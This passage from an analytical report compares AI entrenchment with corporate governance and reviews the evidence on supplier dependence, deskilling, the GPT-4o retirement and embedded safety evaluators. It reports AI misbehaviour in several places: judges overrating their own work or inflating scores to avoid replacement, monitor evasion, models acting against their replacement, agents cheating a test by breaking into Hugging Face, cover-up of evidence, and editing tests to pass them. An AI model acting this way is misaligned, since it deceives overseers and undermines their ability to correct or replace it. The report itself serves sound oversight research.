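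Recognition may matter more in other settings. Pombal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that linked self-preference to a model's ability to identify its own writing, and they found a similar link. But a model can recognize a familiar style and rate it highly without aiming to protect its position, much as a teacher may give a high mark to an essay that sounds like her own.

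Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to influence its evaluation deliberately, but there is no sign that it did. Anthropic found that the model had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. Deliberate tampering with its tests would require a similar ability. The ability is not evidence of intent to tamper, but it makes the absence of visible tampering somewhat less reassuring than it would be for a weaker model.

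If a hospital keeps the worse system because of a biased evaluation, the harm to oversight can be the same whether or not the bias was intended. But intent affects how far the hospital can trust the results after someone has measured the bias. If a judge overrates itself by 4 points out of habit, the hospital can subtract 4 points or use another judge. A judge that overrates itself in order to stay in use may grade fairly while researchers are measuring its bias, then inflate its own score when the hospital is choosing a system. The most direct test for this motive would be to have the same model grade the same answers with and without being told that a low score will lead to its replacement.

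## Could an organization become unable to replace an AI system?

An organization might keep a mediocre AI system because removing it would cost too much, just as a board keeps a chief executive who has made manager-specific investments. This could happen even if the system did nothing to cause it. The cost depends on what the organization wants to replace. An organization that relies on one model will have trouble switching even to a newer version from the same developer. One that relies on a single supplier can take the newer version but not a competitor's product. One that relies on AI in general can change suppliers but can't go back to having people do the work.

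An insurer that uses a model to process claims might spend $100,000 on testing to move to its supplier's next model. Moving to a competing supplier's model would cost $2 million, because the insurer would have to rebuild the software that connects the model to its records. Going back to human claims handlers would cost $30 million, because most of them have left. This insurer depends heavily on AI, somewhat on its supplier and hardly at all on its current model.

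### Work that only the system understands

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a first version of its coding tool, Claude Code. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the records have gaps and software generated some of the remaining lines automatically.

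Few other companies are likely to be this dependent. A study in *Science*, cited by Fortune (2026), found that AI had written about 29 percent of American programmers' Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Writing most of the code does not by itself make Claude irreplaceable, because engineers and other models can read what it wrote. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, including in how easily another engineer can understand and build on it. The amount of code is the harder problem. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review became a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic chose that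 quotation, and it doesn't show how many others feel this way.

In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If the increase was fourfold, a team that lost all its AI tools would keep a quarter of its output. A team that switched to a competitor's model would lose only the difference in output between the two models, which the survey did not cover.

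Anthropic has also kept replacing the model that does the work. Its chart of coding sessions covers five Claude models, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent, although a Claude model judged success. Anthropic's experience is therefore good evidence of dependence on AI, but it also suggests that a company this dependent can still change models several times a year. It is weak evidence about dependence on a supplier, since Anthropic makes Claude and has no reason to buy a competitor's product.

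### Skills the staff have lost

If people lose the ability to do the work themselves, an organization can't easily return to working without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centers that in late 2021 began using software to highlight possible growths. Doctors used the software for some examinations and not for others, so the researchers could see how they performed without it after getting used to it.

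The study compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. The size of the drop is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been practicing for nearly 28 years on average.

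The researchers compared two different periods, so the drop might have had other causes. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, points out that seasonal variation or other changes in the patients could still explain it. The review found no other direct evidence that AI had made doctors worse at unaided work. Doctors in the Polish study also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so most of the growths they missed may have been less serious.

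A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the percentage of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

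| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using the software was statistically significant. In the Norwegian study, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower after they stopped using the software than before they started, with a confidence interval from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 percent. The Norwegian results make a lasting loss of that size unlikely, although the two studies measured slightly different outcomes.

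Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Skill may fade while people rely on a system and return once they have to work without it. The software also had no measurable benefit for experienced doctors in Norway, who may never have relied on it much.

Even a temporary loss of skill could mislead a hospital about how much its software helps. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28 percent of patients before the software arrived, and now find them in 30 percent with it and 22 percent without it. The software has improved detection by only 2 percentage points, but a hospital that switches it off for a month as a test will see detection drop by 8 points and may conclude that it can't do without the software.

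The hospital would then depend on AI in general, but it could probably still change its supplier. Pedersen and colleagues cite a comparison that found only minor differences between detection systems from different companies.

### Processes built around one supplier

There is less evidence about how hard it is to leave an AI supplier. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but heavy use does not make a tool hard to replace. A programmer who gives instructions in ordinary English might need only a few days to get used to a competitor's tool. A bank that has spent a year connecting a model to its records, testing the results and getting its lawyers' approval would need much longer to switch.

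These costs may differ a lot between suppliers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites a 2002 study by Chen and Hitt that found large differences among online stockbrokers. It also cites Engels (2016), who argues that customers who can't take their data with them have less bargaining power when the supplier changes its prices or service. In the insurer's case, the supplier could raise its price by almost $2 million in total before the insurer would gain by leaving. The supplier would collect this rent and could still replace the model whenever it liked.

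Suppliers replace models that customers have built on. OpenAI offers organizations whose work relies on an older model only "a limited transition period", according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. A customer can avoid this risk by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. For many uses, that lag matters less than having a model that no supplier can withdraw.

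### Users who want to keep a model

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on August 7, 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

Protesters expressed attachment to GPT-4o more often than dependence on it for work. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o over nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a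 relationship with it, and 28 percent mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative.

Neither sample represents ChatGPT's users in general. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, all of them using a protest hashtag. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, to classify the posts.

The protests delayed GPT-4o's removal by about six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13. Wu found that posting peaked around that date, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate how many people wanted the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers had regained access to it, so if OpenAI counted all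 its users, most of them could not have chosen it.

Attachment can weaken oversight if it protects a model with serious faults. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and said GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. On this view, GPT-4o's extra six months were a mild case of entrenchment. But many of the protesters thought the new model was worse for their purposes, and they may have been right. If so, OpenAI served them better by keeping the old one for a while.

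OpenAI said that users' complaints also shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led it to offer more control over how warm the models are. This probably made GPT-4o easier to retire, because users who get the same qualities from a successor have less reason to defend the old model. It may also have made some users more attached to ChatGPT.

### How often the leading model changes

Competition among developers makes long dependence on one model less likely. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed 17 times by June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest since GPT-4's, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over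 three months.

This is strong evidence that customers regularly have a better model to switch to, but not that they switch. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, more than nine times as long as the median leader held the lead. The figures are also for models rather than developers, so some changes in the lead may have been from one model to a newer one by the same developer. Those changes would not show how easily customers can leave that developer.

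Frequent changes in which AI model is best can be a reason to stay with the current supplier. Suppose a competitor's model would save a company $50,000 a week, but the company expects its own supplier to catch up in seven weeks. Switching would save it $350,000 over that time. If the switch costs $500,000, the company should wait, and it may do this several times in a row without being entrenched. It would be entrenched if its supplier stayed behind for a year and it still didn't switch.

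### Stopping a system on purpose

A developer can withdraw a model even when many people are using it. GPT-4o was still ChatGPT's default model when OpenAI undid the flattering update in April 2025, according to Wu. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026 despite the protests.

Both decisions are good evidence that OpenAI's managers still controlled which model ChatGPT's users got. They are weaker evidence that an organization could replace a model it relies on heavily, because in April 2025 OpenAI could go back to an earlier version, and OpenAI says most use had already moved to GPT-5.2 by the time it announced GPT-4o's retirement.

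OpenAI also kept a version of GPT-4o available to developers who had built it into their own software. These developers would probably have found it hardest to switch to another model, so the retirement doesn't show what would happen if they had to. Also, neither decision left anyone without AI.

Pausing the development of new models is a separate problem, and competition may be a bigger obstacle to it than technical dependence. Anthropic argues that a single developer could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which company leads. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic plans research to help build the systems needed to verify this, but they do not exist yet, so nobody can test whether it would. Some models have also acted against their own replacement in simulated companies, which would make replacement harder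 if it happened in real ones.

### What an organization could measure

The most useful measurement would be a trial replacement. The insurer could take 500 recent claims and have them processed four ways: by its current model, by the supplier's next model, by a competitor's model and by staff without AI. Comparing the errors, time and cost would show separately how much the insurer depends on its current model, on the supplier and on AI in general. The current model should not grade the results, because models tend to overrate their own work.

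An organization should also compare its staff's results with figures from before it adopted the system. The hospital that switched off its software found a loss of 8 points because it compared current unaided work with current aided work. The earlier figure of 28 percent would have shown that most of the loss was in its doctors' skills. An organization can collect such a figure only before it adopts a system, so one that already relies on AI may have to use old records or have staff regularly work unaided and track their results over time. The Norwegian results suggest continuing the unaided work for several months before concluding that a skill has been lost.

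For code and other complicated work, managers could pick a few parts each month and ask an engineer to explain and repair them without AI. If the share that engineers can repair keeps falling, the organization is losing its ability to check the AI system as well as to replace it.

An organization should also compare the time it would need to switch systems with the notice its supplier has to give. ChatGPT's users had about two weeks' notice before GPT-4o's final retirement. A company that needs three months to test a new model can't work with such short notice, even if it is happy with its supplier.

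Finally, users can compare answers from the old and new models without knowing which is which. If they still prefer the old model's answers, the organization has a reason to keep it or to ask for a better successor. If the preference disappears, they may mainly need time to get used to the change. A short test can miss things that matter only over months, such as how well a model works with someone's past projects, so the organization should repeat the test after people have used both models.

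## Where does the comparison between executives and AI systems fail, and which safeguards carry over?

A chief executive who keeps his job keeps his salary, status and power over the company, whereas an AI system gains no income or property by staying in use. It also has no employment contract, and whoever controls it can shut it down without giving a reason. A board can motivate a manager with shares or persuade him to leave with severance pay, but neither would work on an AI system, because it owns nothing.

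### Interests and reputation

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an AI system, unlike a person, brings no values of its own to a job. Its "values" are the objectives that people program into it, which can still conflict with what its users want because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. On this view, an AI system has no built-in wish to keep its position.

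Developers train language models on examples and rewards, and cannot directly specify the goals that result. A model that earned high ratings in training by seeming competent might go on hiding its mistakes, whether or not it had anything to gain. A board knows roughly what a chief executive wants, and therefore what to watch for, but an organization has to discover a model's tendencies by testing it, and may test for the wrong ones.

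A bad evaluation also threatens a chief executive's own career, whereas a bad finding about a model mostly hurts its developer, and can hurt it with every customer at once. If one hospital discovers a serious fault in a system that 1,000 hospitals use, the developer could lose 1,000 contracts. The hospital wants to know about the fault, so the developer has a much stronger reason to influence the evaluation than anyone at the hospital does.

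### Copies, retraining and inspection

Researchers cannot see how a company would have done under another manager, but an organization can often compare two AI systems by giving them the same work. It can also repeat a test hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time. If the test reveals a fault, the developer may be able to remove it through further training. A board has no comparable way to remove a chief executive's preference for acquisitions.

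Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings, though usually only with the developer's permission. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control. Inspecting a model makes entrenchment less likely only if someone without a stake in the result can do it. Retraining can also make an evaluation out of date, because the version in use may no longer be the one evaluators tested.

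Some faults are harder to notice when evaluators rely on copies of the same AI model. Suppose five evaluators check a system, and each has a 20 percent chance of missing a particular fault. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if they all use the same model to read the evidence, and the mistakes come from that model, all five will miss it in one case out of five. Five directors can share a blind spot too, but their mistakes normally overlap less because each director judges the evidence separately.

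Evaluators already depend on AI to read evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on site to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. The records may also become less trustworthy. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and said developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

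### What agency theory can say about AI

Economists have long studied agency rents, which are what an agent can keep for himself when the principal cannot watch him closely. In their models, these rents tend to be larger when the task is complex and smaller when many agents compete for the work. The economist Robin Hanson drew on these models to argue that some fears about AI, including a scenario described by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, imply implausibly high rents. Christiano replied that his scenario required only ordinary rents. He argued that if many AI systems each gained a little influence, people could lose much of their share of control over the future even while they grew richer.

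The models cannot settle this disagreement, because they usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and is at least as capable. Suppose a manager tells an AI system to raise the share of software tests that a program passes. The system can do this by repairing the program or by editing the tests. If the manager doesn't know that it can edit the tests, she may get a worse program with a better score. Whether this danger appears in a model depends on whether the model assumes she knows, so the models can't show how often managers overlook such things.

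Competition also works differently among AI systems. A company can run a thousand copies of a model cheaply, but they will not compete the way a thousand job applicants would, because they have the same strengths and faults. For real competition, the company needs different models, preferably from different developers.

LaCroix uses agency theory to classify failures, not to predict their size. An AI system can have the wrong objective, its users can lack information about it, or the people it affects can want different things. The last of these makes entrenchment harder to define. If a hospital's managers want to keep a system because it saves money and patients want to replace it because it makes mistakes, whether it is entrenched depends on whose interests count. Corporate law partly settles this question for companies, because directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders,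 but there is no such rule about whom an AI system should serve.

LaCroix also draws on Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield's idea of treating an AI system's objective as an incomplete contract. No contract can cover every situation, so customs, common sense and the courts fill the gaps in contracts between people. A new employee told to "get the boxes across the room quickly" will not knock over a vase in the way, even if nobody mentioned it. An AI system may follow some of these customs if it has learned them, but nobody can take it to court. This suggests that a board's informal ways of controlling a manager may be harder to transfer to AI systems than its written rules.

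Weitzel, in *AI Governance as Corporate Governance*, is more optimistic. He argues that corporate theorists have spent a century on what AI researchers call the alignment problem and that AI researchers should borrow their solutions, though he accepts that the two fields differ and the solutions will need adapting. He tried one of them, a governance structure with several tiers, and reports that it gave better control and performance than a single AI agent. This result supports using tiers in software design, but it is weaker evidence that they prevent entrenchment, because supervisors that run on the same model as the workers may repeat their mistakes.

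Some arrangements are easier with AI systems than with people. A board either keeps a chief executive or dismisses him, but an organization can adjust how much weight it gives an AI system's advice. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, represents this as

decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation,

where the reference comes from a method that the organization has validated separately, and α runs from 0 to 1. If an insurer's AI system recommends setting aside $10 million for claims, its older method recommends $8 million, and α is 0.25, the insurer sets aside $8.5 million. It can raise α as evidence accumulates that the system is reliable, and lower it when results get worse. In Dixon's simulations, a policy of adjusting α over time worked best in most conditions, but when the AI was consistently poor, a simpler rule that immediately moved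 toward the reference did better. The method works only while the organization maintains the reference, so it also guards against the kind of dependence that makes a system hard to remove.

### Who would be entrenched?

When an organization keeps a bad AI system, the party that benefits may be its developer or the manager who bought it. Developers replace their models several times a year and usually keep their customers, so the developer's position outlasts any one model. If a hospital's head of technology spent $5 million on a system and told the board that it would pay for itself, she has a reason to choose a test that the system will pass, even if neither the model nor its developer influences her.

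These explanations predict different behavior. A developer would resist a switch to a competitor's model but welcome a switch to its own next model. The hospital's head of technology may resist any change that makes her original purchase look like a mistake, while her successor would probably care much less. A model protecting itself would resist replacement even by its own developer's next version. An organization that records who opposed each proposed replacement, and why, would have some evidence for telling these cases apart.

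The corporate evidence applies most directly to AI developers, because their executives have salaries, shares and reputations that depend on the models passing evaluations. These executives can also influence who evaluates the models, just as a chief executive can influence who sits on the board. Research on directors and pay consultants is therefore a better guide to how a developer might treat its evaluators than to how a model might treat them.

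### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea for OpenAI, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Altman promised evaluators the same access as employees.

Anthropic went further toward this in its agreement with METR. By October 15, six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They did not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute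 in public.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. The table summarizes the terms as described by Mother Jones and by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can interview |
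| Goodfire | The models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success | Covers one training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job. He still thinks the agreements are valuable and the evaluators were well chosen.

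#### Who appoints them

Both companies choose their own evaluators, and in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the team. The closest corporate parallel is a chief executive who helps choose directors. In Shivdasani and Yermack's study, investors reacted less favorably to new independent directors when the chief executive had this role.

The prospect of more work could also make an evaluator cautious. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their six-week pilot with an eight-week assessment in early 2027 that gives broader access. This is a sensible way to build trust, but Transluce will publish its first findings while it hopes to be invited back, much as a director may hope to be renominated.

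METR's experience is some evidence against this worry. Five months after METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator. METR reported on October 22 that a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found several new vulnerabilities, and OpenAI signed its agreement with METR the following month. A less prominent evaluator might be easier to drop.

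#### Who pays them

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, raises the same conflict of interest as hiring pay consultants who had other business with the companies they advised. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly. The two were already business partners under an agreement, announced the previous December, to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). If Accenture found Claude dangerous, it would harm a product that its own staff sell and use.

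A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The experience with pay consultants supports the same rule, which Accenture would not meet. Goodfire might be a borderline case, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, although Goodfire turned the idea down. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

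METR is better protected because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But even a well-funded evaluator depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models.

#### Who informs them

A board that hears only from the chief executive may never learn that he is failing, and evaluators can have the same problem. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, the company provided all the non-public evidence through documents, written answers and interviews (METR, 2025). Employee-level access improves on this because evaluators can look for evidence that nobody thought to give them.

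OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom to do this. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Evaluators also cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that the industry does not yet have agreed standards for embedded evaluations.

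Unplanned conversations matter because employees may reveal things their managers would not, as Sutskever did in his memo to OpenAI's board about Altman. Recent dismissals at OpenAI may make employees more reluctant to speak, even if the dismissals were justified. In October 2026, the company fired three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were "afraid to speak".

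Some confidentiality may be justified. Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards suggests that people share less with a monitor who might use the information against them. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, so Apollo may hear more than it would if it could publish every remark. Apollo can also disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Directors in Adams and Ferreira's model cannot do this.

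The model is also a reason to separate advice from monitoring. Goodfire mainly gives advice, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who have good reason to be open with it. Its work should not count as a substitute for an evaluator who reports to the public.

#### Who controls publication

Developers used to have more control over what outsiders learned. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant". Under the new agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for evaluators also include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is reasonable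 for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but for other findings it could let a company announce a fix before the public hears about the problem.

By early December 2026, only Anthropic's program had produced a published assessment, and Anthropic had removed most of METR's most informative evidence from it. Transluce announced its six-week pilot on November 13, so it could not finish before late December, and Apollo's four-month project will run into 2027. OpenAI and METR had not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, which will cover monitoring.

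### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement on AI safety. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The agreement is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

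Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and work with an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee is to oversee this work and receive reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor or evaluator. This is better than having a board rely on management, because directors could compare the reports and ask about any differences.

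The accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company can therefore look for a lenient auditor. To prevent this, the new board committee could itself choose, pay and dismiss the outside evaluator, as compensation committees do with pay consultants.

This would help only if the directors were willing to use their power, and according to the trial judge, Tesla's compensation committee was not. A committee of directors also has a narrower job than the public might assume. It serves the company and its shareholders, so it may accept a risk that falls mainly on other people.

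ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord. The agreements are a start on the outside evaluation, but they do not show whether a board committee will act on the findings. The findings may also be less informative than the accord implies. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings where researchers test a model.

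Governments could appoint evaluators themselves, but those evaluators would also need a right of access. Anthropic did not choose the staff of the UK AI Security Institute, yet it could decline to let them test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Leicht, in *send them in*, argues that the American government should empower outside evaluators and secure their access to the leading developers. A law requiring audits could do this, but if it let each developer choose and pay its own auditor, it would preserve the conflict of interest that the stock exchanges tried to remove from executive pay.
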